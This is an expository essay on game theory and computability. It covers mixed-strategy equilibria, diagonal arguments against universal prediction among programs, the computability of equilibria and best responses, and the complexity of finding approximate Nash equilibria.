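# Mixed strategies, approximation and the limits of mutual prediction among computable players

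## Two programs that try to predict each other

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Each player does better if he can predict the others' choices, so every prediction has to take account of other predictions, including predictions of itself. The standard theory handles this circularity by letting players choose at random and looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of probabilities for each player's choices such that no player would gain by changing only his own. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has one, but his proof does not show how the players would find it. Since the 1980s, economists, logicians and computer scientists have asked how much of the result still holds when the players are computer programs, which have to calculate both their predictions and their choices.

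This circular reasoning is older than the theory. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern used an episode from Arthur Conan Doyle to describe it in a 1928 book on economic forecasting and again in a 1935 essay on perfect foresight. Sherlock Holmes is on the train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. His enemy Professor Moriarty has seen him leave and can hire a faster train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and if both men get out at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. If Moriarty is going to Dover, Holmes should get out at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and stop at Canterbury too, so Holmes should stay on the train. Moriarty can also work that out, and so on. Morgenstern thought that only an arbitrary decision could end the chain.

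In 1928 John von Neumann published a way out, the minimax theorem. It guarantees each player an optimal strategy in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in many of these games that strategy picks an action at random with particular probabilities. In their book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, he and Morgenstern later applied the theorem to the train journey. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces their numbers. Moriarty gets 100 for catching Holmes at either station, 0 if he goes to Dover while Holmes slips out at Canterbury, and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover alone. Holmes tries to keep Moriarty's payoff low. In the solution, Moriarty goes on to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes does so with probability 0.4.

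The chain of reasoning stops there because neither player can do better by switching stations. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4, Moriarty averages 0.4 × 100 = 40 by going to Dover and 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 by going to Canterbury. Even if he knows Holmes's probabilities exactly, he can do no better than 40. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, Holmes loses 40 on average at either station.

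Under these strategies the two men meet, and Holmes dies, with probability 0.48. He escapes to the Continent with probability 0.16 and evades Moriarty by getting out at Canterbury with probability 0.36. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that Holmes is as good as "48% dead" when the train pulls out, and that Conan Doyle's ending, in which Holmes gets out at Canterbury and watches Moriarty rush past, is somewhat misleading. Carter objects that this confuses the odds before the journey with what happens on it. Each man does get out at one station or the other, and Conan Doyle's ending is a possible outcome of optimal play. The slip is small, but the difference between a player's probabilities and his action matters a great deal when the players are programs.

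### Games, equilibria and programs

A finite game has a finite number of players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, makes the usual assumption that players rank uncertain outcomes by their expected payoff, the average of the payoffs weighted by probability. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is a mixed strategy that picks one action with certainty. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others.

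The main example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability q. Player 1 then expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. His only best response is heads if q is above 1/2 and tails if q is below 1/2. If q is exactly 1/2, every strategy gives him an expected payoff of 0. Player 2 faces the same choice with the payoffs reversed. The game's only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with both players showing heads with probability 1/2.

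In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only his own strategy. If player 1 shows heads with probability 0.51 and player 2 with probability 0.5, player 2 could gain 0.02 by always showing tails, so the pair is a 0.02-Nash equilibrium. The notion goes back to Roy Radner in the 1970s. Rubinstein (1998) motivates it in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* by arguing that a player used to one way of behaving needs more than a tiny gain to change.

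Nash proved that an equilibrium exists by assigning to each combination of mixed strategies the set of combinations in which every player makes a best response to it. Each set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If a sequence of combinations converges and best responses to them also converge, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the combinations. A fixed-point theorem of Shizuo Kakutani then shows that some combination belongs to its own set. That combination is an equilibrium because each player's strategy in it is a best response to the others.

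The standard model of computation is the Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape of cells, a finite number of internal states, and a rule that assigns to each state and tape symbol a next state, a symbol to write and a direction to move. The machine halts if it reaches a final state, which may never happen. According to a common form of the Church–Turing thesis, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. An impossibility result about these machines therefore applies to any method that can be written down as a set of rules, however much time and memory it uses. A function is computable if some program computes it and always halts. A real number is computable if a program can approximate it to any requested precision, as with 1/2, √2 and π. Some programs also flip coins, so even a complete description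 of one determines only the probabilities of its outputs.

### Matching pennies with open source code

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider two Turing machines with unlimited computing power that play matching pennies. Each begins deliberating with a full description of the world, including its opponent's source code. It is not obvious that such a pair can exist, because if program A contains the text of B, and B contains the text of A, then A seems to contain a copy of itself plus additional text.

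The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that a programmer can always write a program as though it had its own text at hand. Rubinstein gives the example of a program that prints C when its input is its own description and D otherwise. The program cannot store that whole description, which is longer than any text inside it. Instead, it has four commands. The first writes an exact copy of the other three on the tape. Those three check that the input also has four commands, that its last three match the text on the tape, and that its first is the instruction to write exactly that text. Because the stored text serves as both data and instructions, the program can recognize its own description without storing all of it. The same method lets two programs each have the other's code at hand.

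Suppose both players are deterministic programs, and each correctly predicts the other's action and plays a best response to it. If player 1 shows heads, player 2 predicts heads and shows tails. But then player 1 predicts tails and shows tails, which contradicts the assumption that he shows heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. In every cell of the table, one player would do better by switching, so the players cannot both predict correctly and both best respond. This inconsistency follows from the lack of a pure equilibrium and has nothing to do with computation, so players with miraculous insight instead of programs would face it too.

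Non-termination is a separate obstacle, which arises when both programs try to predict each other by simulation. The obvious way for program A to predict B's action is to run B's code. If B's code begins by running A, the simulated A begins by running B, and so on without end, so neither program ever chooses an action. If B ignores its opponent, A can run B to the end and win every time, because a universal machine can reproduce any program's behaviour step by step from its description.

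In a coordination game, the inconsistency can disappear while the non-termination remains. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players choose a or b and get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose a, they get 2 and 1; if both choose b, they get 1 and 2. If both players forecast a and choose a, their forecasts are correct and their choices are rational, and the same is true of b. But two programs that each simulate the opponent and then copy its action will run forever without reaching either of these pure-strategy equilibria.

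The ordinary description of a game doesn't specify what happens if the two programs run for ever. Rubinstein therefore gives each player a default action, which he plays whenever his program fails to halt or prints nonsense. Let b be the default for both players in the Battle of the Sexes. Then the copying program always ends up with a best response. If its opponent halts, it copies the opponent's action. If its opponent is another copier, both run for ever and both play b. The same happens against a contrarian, a program that simulates its opponent and does the opposite.

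If the defaults differ, say a for player 1 and b for player 2, no program for player 1 makes a best response to all opponents, because every program fails against the contrarian. If player 1's program halts with an action, the contrarian chooses the other one. If player 1's program never halts, neither does the contrarian, and the two defaults do not match. Rubinstein observes more generally that a program that makes a best response to all opponents exists whenever the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium.

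He also gives a game in which the defaults do not form an equilibrium, although a good equilibrium exists. Player 1's payoff is again listed first.

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: a | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1: b | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: c | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

If both players choose a, each gets 3. The default action is b for both. Player 1's best response to a is a, and his best response to b is c. Since b is never a best response for him, his program has to halt with a or c. An opponent that simulates his program can answer a with b and c with a, so player 1's choice is wrong either way. This opponent is strange, though, because when player 1 chooses a, it gets 2 when it could have had 3. The example proves that no program can best respond to every conceivable opponent, but not that two sensible programs must fail against each other.

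The halting problem might seem to be the underlying obstacle to mutual prediction. No program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Similarly, in games, no player's program can determine, for every opponent, whether that opponent halts when given the player's program as input. If a player's program could do this, one could build an opponent that runs it on the opponent's own description, halts if the answer is "does not halt", and loops forever if the answer is "halts". Diagonal arguments like this one build a program that runs the predictor on the program's own description and does the opposite of what is predicted.

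A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program halts. A player with this oracle can predict any ordinary program by checking whether it halts and, if it does, running it. As Fallenstein and colleagues point out, the oracle does not help against an opponent who also has one, because it only covers programs without an oracle. Giving both players a stronger oracle that covers programs with a halting oracle repeats the problem one level higher. If a device answers with certainty about programs that can use it, some program can query it about what the program itself will do, then do the opposite. Reflective oracles, which give the paper its title, avoid this by answering some questions at random.

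### A program that defeats its own forecast

So far the predictor has had to forecast a definite action. Nash's theorem suggests a weaker requirement, in which programs may flip coins and the predictor only has to estimate the probability of each action, within some margin of error. A slightly different diagonal argument shows that no predictor can meet even this requirement for all programs.

Let P be any program that takes the text of another program, always halts, and returns a number p between 0 and 1, its forecast of the probability that the other program will print 1. Let D be a deterministic program that obtains its own text, by Kleene's theorem, and runs P on it. D prints 1 if p is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

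D always halts, because P does. If p is at most 1/2, the true probability that D prints 1 is 1, so the forecast misses by 1 − p, which is at least 1/2. If p is above 1/2, the true probability is 0, so the forecast misses by p, which is more than 1/2. Every computable predictor therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1/2, and a predictor that ignores its input and always returns 1/2 is never off by more than that.

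The argument still holds if P only has to be right to within 0.4. It also holds if the programs P has to forecast can flip coins, because D flips none and is still one of them. If P itself flips coins, its forecast can vary between runs, so one run of P does not determine the forecast that D must contradict. D can instead go through the possible sequences of coin flips one by one, recording what P returns for each, until it has covered 98 per cent of the probability. Forecasts on one side of 1/2 then account for at least 49 per cent of the probability, and D prints the output that contradicts them. P is therefore off by 1/2 or more in at least 49 per cent of its runs.

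D was built to defeat P, but it is also a sensible player in matching pennies. Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, and suppose player 1, who has to match, relies on P and so shows heads if P gives player 2 more than an even chance of heads, and tails otherwise. Player 2's best response is to show tails if P gives him more than an even chance of heads, and heads otherwise. This is exactly the program D, and it wins every round. If a player relies on a computable predictor, an opponent who can run the same predictor can beat him.

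The program D differs from the players in Nash's proof in how it responds to a probability of exactly 1/2. As the forecast rises past 1/2, D switches from printing 1 for certain to printing 0 for certain, skipping the only forecast that could have come true. Best responses in matching pennies jump in the same way, but when the opponent's probability is exactly 1/2, every mixture of heads and tails is a best response. These mixtures fill the gap in the graph, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees an equilibrium there. D has to respond in one particular way at 1/2, and its rule makes the forecast wrong.

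The diagonal argument still allows some predictors. P might cover only some programs and leave out D, or it might fail to halt on some inputs. P might also be uncomputable, or the programs it predicts might be unable to run it. Each of these options gives up something that a perfectly rational player was supposed to have.

### Is perfect rationality possible for a machine?

The economist Ken Binmore brought this line of thought into game theory. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) began with the disarray of the subject, which had at least ten rival equilibrium notions for games in which a move may reveal information, each with a serious case in its favour. In the second part of the work, Binmore (1988) explored how to model rational players as computing machines. In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore supposes that the machines exchange their code numbers before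 play, so that each has every detail of the other's design. A universal Turing machine can use the code number to predict its opponent, but it cannot predict perfectly while also taking part in the game, and in this sense Binmore called perfect rationality "an unattainable ideal".

In 1990 Luca Anderlini, whom Rubinstein credits, along with Binmore, for many of these ideas, proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. He extended the result to the case where all the machines are economic optimisers, so it still holds when perverse opponents, such as the one that gave up a payoff of 3 for a payoff of 2, are ruled out. He traced the failure to the fact that no machine can always decide whether its opponent is rational.

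Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, is more hopeful. He shows that two agents whose computable algorithms are common knowledge between them can act rationally and reach a Nash equilibrium, provided that the game belongs to a natural class of solvable games and the opponent's algorithm is also rational. Rational play is possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them. The impossibility results in general seem to rule out a universal player but not two programs that suit each other, and they don't explain how two players would come to have programs made for the same domain.

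The importance of these results for economics is open to dispute. Rubinstein himself doubts that the lack of a universal player does much to justify the study of bounded rationality. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from plainer limits on time, the size of the machine, and what it can compute and observe. In a later survey, Binmore argued that the foundations of game theory were "a mess" and that one ought to model how players think, preferably as computing machines. Eddie Dekel raised a broader objection in *Discussion of "Foundations of Game Theory"*, agreeing that the foundations needed work but finding the focus on machines "too restrictive". He argued that the assumption that people decide as automata do needs as much justification as an assumption from psychology or a model of learning.

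Dekel also defended the Bayesian approach, in which a player assigns probabilities to whatever he is unsure of and maximises his expected payoff. Binmore had complained that this approach leaves no room for conscious choice, because it defines a state of the world to include everything, including the player's own action. Dekel answered by letting each player be uncertain about a world that excludes his own choice. He conceded that common knowledge of rationality then leads only to rationalizability, which requires each choice to be a best response to some belief about other rational players but does not require that belief to be correct. In matching pennies, every choice meets this condition.

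The objection is fair as a point about human beings, but it does not affect the diagonal argument, which concerns only players that are programs. The Bayesian approach does not avoid the argument either. A player who assigns probabilities to his opponent's actions has a forecast, and a program that calculates such a forecast for every possible opponent is another instance of P.

### Predicting the action and predicting the strategy

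Holmes's case involved two kinds of prediction. Action prediction means predicting the action an opponent will actually take, as when Moriarty works out that Holmes will get out at Canterbury. Strategy prediction means predicting, exactly or approximately, the probabilities with which the opponent will take each action. In a game without a pure equilibrium, two players who both succeed at action prediction cannot both be making best responses. Two players who both succeed only at strategy prediction can, and von Neumann's solution still holds even if Holmes and Moriarty know each other's probabilities exactly.

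Suppose each player in matching pennies uses a program that ignores the opponent's code, flips a fair coin and shows the result. Anyone who reads the code can tell that the probability of heads is 1/2, but not which way the coin will fall, provided that only the player sees it. Both programs halt, their code is open to inspection, and they form a Nash equilibrium. The obstacles to mutual prediction don't arise, because neither program tries to predict anything.

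It is much less clear why a program that predicts its opponent and then makes a best response should also flip a coin. If it reads the coin-flipper's code, it finds a probability of 1/2 and calculates that heads, tails and every mixture of the two earn 0 on average. Flipping a coin is then a best response, but so is showing heads every time. If the program always shows heads, the next opponent that reads its code can exploit it, so the equilibrium no longer holds.

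This is true of mixed equilibria in general, not only in matching pennies. Nash (1951), in *Non-cooperative Games*, states that a player at an equilibrium uses a pure strategy only if it is optimal. All the actions he mixes therefore have the same expected payoff, and he would lose nothing by playing any one of them with certainty. Osborne derives the same result for two-player games with two actions each, where a strategy that gives both actions a positive probability is never the unique best response.

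Osborne also offers an interpretation in which nobody has to randomise. Each player is replaced by a large population in which half the members always show heads and the other half always show tails, and members of the two populations are paired at random. An observer would see the same pattern of play as in the mixed equilibrium. This interpretation suits animals or anonymous traders, but it doesn't help two particular programs that can read each other's code, because each could immediately determine whether its opponent always shows heads or always shows tails.

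In the mixed equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. Besides its two pure equilibria, the game has a mixed one in which player 1 chooses a with probability 2/3 and player 2 chooses a with probability 1/3. Player 2 gets 1 when they meet at a and 2 when they meet at b, so she is indifferent between the two only if player 1 chooses a exactly twice as often as b. If player 1's payoff for meeting at a rises from 2 to 3, player 2's probability of choosing a must fall from 1/3 to 1/4 to keep him indifferent, while his own stays at 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, both before and after this change, he would earn just as much by always choosing a or always choosing b. Even a program that knows its opponent's strategy perfectly and computes best responses without error therefore can't derive the probability 2/3 from that calculation.

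## Computing an equilibrium or a best response

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but players that are programs also have to find one. When all payoffs are whole numbers, an algorithm can always do so. For a two-player game, it goes through every way of choosing which actions each player uses. For each choice, it solves linear equations and inequalities to check whether some probabilities make all of a player's chosen actions equally good and none of the others better. There are finitely many choices, and by Nash's theorem at least one works. With three or more players, the equations contain products of probabilities, and the solutions can be irrational. Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, cite a theorem of Bubelis that for any number between 0 and 1 that solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients,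 there is a three-player game in which every equilibrium gives a particular action exactly that probability. Algorithms can still approximate a solution to any requested precision.

Crook and Pauly also point out that if every player can work out his own part of an equilibrium, the players together have computed one. So if no program can find an equilibrium, the usual reason for expecting rational players to reach one no longer applies.

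### Payoffs known only by approximation

Payoffs can be any real numbers, and a program cannot read an arbitrary real number in full. In the standard model, the program instead receives each payoff as an infinite sequence of fractions, the nth of which is within 2⁻ⁿ of the payoff. Under this model, no algorithm finds an equilibrium of every finite game.

The smallest example has a single player, for whom an equilibrium is an optimal choice. Action A is worth 0 and action B is worth x. The player must choose B with probability 0 if x is negative and with probability 1 if x is positive. If x is 0, any probability is optimal.

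Suppose a program could compute a correct probability for every x, and give it the approximations 0, 0, 0 and so on. It must output the probability to within, say, 1/4 after reading some finite number n of them, and these fit every x closer to 0 than 2⁻ⁿ. If the output is 1/2 or less, let x be a positive number smaller than 2⁻ⁿ, so the correct probability is 1. If the output is more than 1/2, let x be a negative number closer to 0 than 2⁻ⁿ, so the correct probability is 0. Either way, the output is off by at least 1/2. The program fails even though any probability is correct at x = 0, because it cannot distinguish 0 from nearby numbers on either side.

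The player can make an ε-optimal choice by reading an approximation within ε of x, then choosing B if the approximation is positive and A otherwise. If he chooses B, x is above −ε, and if he chooses A, x is below ε, so he loses less than ε in either case. An approximate equilibrium of any finite game can be found in a similar way, by rounding every payoff to a rational number within ε/2 of it and computing an exact equilibrium of the rounded game. Rounding changes the expected payoff of any strategy by at most ε/2, so it changes the difference in expected payoff between two strategies by at most ε. Therefore no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies in the original game.

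When several players each approximate an equilibrium, they may fail to coordinate. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose a, 1 + x each if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. Both run the same program, which chooses b if its approximation of x is positive and a otherwise. If x is very close to 0, one player's approximation may be positive and the other's negative. They then choose differently and get nothing, although each has computed his part of an ε-equilibrium.

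Pauly (2009), in *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?*, measures how far exact equilibria are from being computable. One problem counts as no harder than another if a hypothetical device that solves the second would let a program solve the first. On this scale, finding a pure equilibrium in a game that has one is exactly as hard as picking the best action from a list. Pauly uses a version of matching pennies to show that mixed equilibria are harder to find. Player 2 pays player 1 an amount a if both show heads, b − a if both show tails, and nothing if they differ, where a lies between 0 and b. If b is positive, player 2 shows tails in equilibrium with probability a/b, so solving the game means dividing a by b. If b is 0, every payoff is 0 and any strategy will do, but a program that reads only approximations of a and b can never be sure that b is 0. Even when b is one billionth,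 so that every payoff is within a billionth of 0, the right probability may be 1/3 or 2/3, depending on a. A device that picks the best action from a list does not help with this division. Pauly also proves that finding a correlated equilibrium, in which the players may act on a shared random signal, is just as hard as finding a mixed one.

He later proved that solving two-player games is exactly as hard as doing finitely many such divisions in parallel. Crook and Pauly extended the analysis to any number of players. They showed that a program could solve any finite game with two calls to a device that solves two-player games, where the second game may depend on the solution of the first. They suspect that one call would be enough, but have no proof.

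It follows from this classification that a program can compute the equilibrium of any game that has only one. If player 1 gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, a program can also compute that payoff, even where it cannot compute the strategies. This result covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Equilibria in general are also limit-computable, which means that a program's guesses converge to a right answer, but with no indication of how close they are. Crook and Pauly's program writes an equilibrium digit by digit and sometimes erases everything and starts again, but only finitely many times. In the one-player example, it starts with A and switches to B if an approximation ever shows that x is positive.

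After its last restart, such a program computes an equilibrium, so every game with computable payoffs has a computable equilibrium. But no single program finds one for all games, which resembles Canning's finding that rational play needs a different algorithm for each domain.

A Las Vegas algorithm makes random guesses and may announce at any time that it has failed, but if it never does, its output is correct. Crook and Pauly show that such an algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium with a positive chance of success in every game. However, no program can compute a positive lower bound on this chance from the payoffs, so no single positive bound holds for all games.

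The division a/b illustrates the reason. The algorithm can flip a coin to guess whether b is 0. If it guesses that b is 0, it prints 0, and it reports failure if b turns out to be positive. If it guesses that b is positive, it picks a random deadline and divides if the approximations prove b positive by then. The smaller b is, the later that proof arrives, and the less likely it is to meet the deadline.

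A Monte Carlo algorithm may fail by producing no output, without reporting the failure, but a program can compute a lower bound on the algorithm's chance of success from the number of players and actions. A player can therefore have either a known lower bound on the chance of success or a warning of failure, but not both.

The warning is of little use to a player who has to act, because the Las Vegas algorithm may have printed a thousand digits on the guess that b is 0 before an approximation shows otherwise. Its guarantee applies to runs that never end, so a player who must move now cannot know that his answer will stand. An ε-equilibrium is more useful in practice, since a program can always find one and can detect when it has finished.

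### Computable strategies with no computable best response

In a finite game played once, a player can easily find a best response to a single opponent's known choice by looking it up in the table. When a player has infinitely many actions, there may be no program that always finds a best response. *Computational Playability of Backward-Induction Solutions and Nash Equilibria* (Tashiro, 1997) describes a game in which player 1 names a number x, and player 2 sees it and names a number y. Each player wants to minimize his own loss. Player 2's loss is x if y encodes a complete, halting run of program number x on its own number, and x + y + 1 otherwise. Anyone can calculate the loss for a given pair. But if program x halts, player 2's best response is to name the run, and if it doesn't, his best response is to name 0. A program that always gave the best response would therefore solve the halting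 problem. However, player 2 can always keep his loss within 1 of the minimum by naming 0.

Tashiro's result extends one that Michael Rabin published in 1957, about a game in which player 2 can always win but has no computable strategy that is sure to win. Player 1 names x, player 2 names y, and player 1 names z. Player 1 wins if a certain program, given z, prints x + y. Rabin chose the program so that infinitely many numbers never appear among its outputs, but no program can list infinitely many of these missing numbers. Player 2 wins by choosing y so that x + y is a missing number. A program that did this for every x would list infinitely many missing numbers, which is impossible.

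Repeating a finite game infinitely many times can have the same effect. A strategy in a repeated game specifies an action after every possible history of play, and it is computable if a program that always halts calculates that action from the history. Theorists commonly evaluate the payoffs by their long-run average, which is unaffected by any finite number of rounds, or by discounting, which multiplies the weight of each successive round by a factor δ between 0 and 1, so that later rounds count for less.

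Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a computable strategy that has a best response but no computable one when payoffs are long-run averages. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, started from research on finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, and although finding it may take a more powerful machine, a Turing machine can always do it. Nachbar and Zame asked whether Turing machines could also find best responses to each other. They proved that in a large class of discounted games, some computable strategies have a best response but none that a Turing machine can play.

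The construction in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) uses the same kind of diagonal argument as Nachbar and Zame's. Suppose all programs are numbered and each is run on its own number. Some halt and print 0 (zero programs), some halt and print something else (nonzero programs), and some never halt. Suppose also that a sorting program always halts and prints 1 for every zero program and 0 for every nonzero program, with either answer allowed for the rest. If it prints 0 for its own number, it is a zero program and should have printed 1. If it prints 1, it is a nonzero program and should have printed 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no such sorting program exists.

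The construction turns this into a series of tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Let both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect; if only one defects, he gets 4 and the other gets 0. Player 2 cooperates until player 1 defects, and then defects forever, except that rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. In round 2ᵗ, player 1 is supposed to cooperate if program t is a zero program and defect if it is a nonzero program. Player 2 doesn't know whether program t will halt, so he can't check the answer immediately and runs the program for a few more steps in every later round. If it halts and player 1's answer was wrong, player 2 defects forever.

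Player 2's strategy is computable, since each round takes a finite amount of work. Player 1 can average at most 3 against it, which he achieves by cooperating outside the tests and answering every test correctly. The tests are too rare to affect the average. But answering every test correctly would require sorting the zero programs from the nonzero ones, which no program can do. Every computable strategy therefore eventually gives a wrong answer, player 2 discovers it, and player 1 averages at most 1. So no computable strategy is an ε-best response for any ε below 2. If player 1's optimal strategy also punishes defection, it forms a Nash equilibrium with player 2's, although only player 2's is computable.

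The problem is not limited to opponents who never forgive. Fortnow and Whang (1994), in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, give player 1 a grace period, after which they compare his strategy only with others that began in the same way. They still find a strategy for player 2 in the prisoner's dilemma that has a best response, but against which no computable strategy comes within ε of the best for any ε below 1, however long the grace period. Player 2 needs only a polynomial-time program, one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds played.

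Dargaj and Simonsen determined exactly which games have this problem under long-run averages. If player 1's highest possible payoff in a round is the same whatever action player 2 takes, every computable strategy of player 2 has a computable best response. Player 1 runs player 2's program to find the next action and plays the best answer to it. If that highest payoff depends on player 2's action, player 2 can reward and punish player 1, and he has a computable strategy with a best response but no computable best response. He also has a computable strategy with no best response, in which he withholds the reward until player 1 gives a signal. If the signal comes in round t, he punishes player 1 in only one of every t + 1 rounds from then on. Player 1 therefore always does better by signalling later, but does worst if he never signals.

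The problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma because player 1 can get 4 if player 2 cooperates but only 1 if he defects. It does not arise in matching pennies, where player 1 can get 1 against either heads or tails. Programs that try to predict each other, however, have more difficulty with matching pennies. It is the standard example of a game in which they fail, while in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma defecting is best whatever the opponent does. Player 1 can always predict a fixed program's next action, but he may be unable to predict how the program will eventually react to what he does now.

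The characterisation covers only pure strategies, and randomisation also makes matching pennies harder. Fortnow and Whang describe a finite automaton that flips coins and plays repeated matching pennies so that player 1 has no best response, computable or not.

### Approximate best responses under discounting

Discounting makes an ε-best response computable because distant rounds have little effect on the total payoff. Successive rounds have weights 1 − δ, (1 − δ)δ, (1 − δ)δ², and so on, which add up to 1. The rounds after round T have a combined weight of δᵀ. If the best and worst payoffs in a single round differ by R, play after round T can change the total by at most δᵀR. Player 1 chooses T so that δᵀR ≤ ε and ignores all later rounds.

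The remaining problem is finite. Player 1 runs player 2's program on every history of fewer than T rounds, which takes a finite time because the program always halts. He then works backwards, first finding the best action in round T for each history of T − 1 rounds. Knowing what he will get in round T, he finds the best action after each history of T − 2 rounds, and so on back to the first round. He follows this plan for T rounds and then plays anything. Compared with a true best response, he loses nothing in the first T rounds and at most ε afterwards.

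In the prisoner's dilemma above, R is 4. With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, T = 36 is long enough, because 4 × 0.9³⁶ is about 0.09. Player 1 has about 69 billion sequences of 36 actions to compare, so the method is computable but slow.

This is consistent with Nachbar and Zame's theorem, which concerns exact best responses. Suppose player 2 sets tests like those above. Player 1 can run the programs to find which ones halt early enough for player 2 to punish a wrong answer within T rounds. He may answer wrongly about the others, but the punishment then comes later and lowers his payoff by less than ε. An exact best response would have to answer those correctly too.

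The argument needs a fixed δ, because T grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Fortnow and Whang show that their negative result holds for discounted games when a single strategy has to do well as δ approaches 1. The argument also needs a computable description of the opponent. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, applies the same truncation to a player who is unsure of his opponent's strategy and assigns probabilities to a list of programs. If a program can generate the list and the probabilities, an ε-best response is again computable. But no program can generate a list of strategy programs that covers every computable strategy, so a player who wants to allow for every computable opponent cannot use this method.

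### The cost of finding an equilibrium

A computable equilibrium may still take too long to compute. The algorithm for two-player games with whole-number payoffs, described at the start, checks every set of actions that each player might use, and the number of sets doubles with each extra action. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. They do not expect such an algorithm for Nash equilibria, and they explain the reasons using two classes of problems, PPAD and FIXP.

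PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its defining problem involves a huge but finite network of points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out, and a short program can find any point's neighbours. Given a point with an arrow going out but none coming in, the task is to find another point with exactly one arrow. Such a point must exist, because the path from the starting point cannot return to an earlier point and so must end. Following the arrows always works, but the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a fast method that works in general. PPAD contains every problem that can be efficiently translated into this one. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

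FIXP contains problems that amount to finding a fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic, maximum and minimum. Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for this class. With a fixed number of players, finding an ε-equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than ε by switching strategies, is still in PPAD. This is a different problem from finding the first few digits of an exact equilibrium, because an ε-equilibrium can be far from every exact one, even when ε is small. Finding an ε-equilibrium is usually the problem that matters to the players, since they care about payoffs.

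A much faster search can find ε-equilibria of two-player games. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits it to a 2003 theorem of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, which shows that some ε-equilibrium uses only a few actions. Let each player have n actions, and scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Take an exact equilibrium, draw k actions at random from each player's mixed strategy, and let each player mix his k draws equally. A standard bound on averages shows that if k is larger than 2 ln(4n)/ε², then with positive probability no action's expected payoff changes by more than ε/2. The drawn actions were all best responses in the exact equilibrium, so they are now within ε of the best, and some ε-equilibrium of this form therefore exists. An algorithm can find it without knowing the exact equilibrium by trying all combinations of k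 draws and checking each one.

The number of combinations is roughly n to the power of log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. This comparison describes very large games. For 1,000 actions and ε = 0.25, the formula gives k = 266, which leaves far too many combinations to check.

When ε is small, probably no method is much faster than this search. According to *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some fixed ε above 0, finding an ε-equilibrium takes about as long as the search, apart from lower-order terms in the exponent. The result depends on the hypothesis that the path problem behind PPAD takes exponential time.

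Polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee an ε-equilibrium for larger values of ε. The best guarantee was just above 1/3 until October 2026, when *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095 for all two-player games. For symmetric games, in which the two players have the same actions and payoffs, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* gives about 0.293. These are still loose approximations. In matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1, player 1 could show heads 80 per cent of the time while player 2 chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and the pair of strategies would count as a 0.3-equilibrium. The guarantees cover the worst case, and small games like this one are easy to solve exactly.

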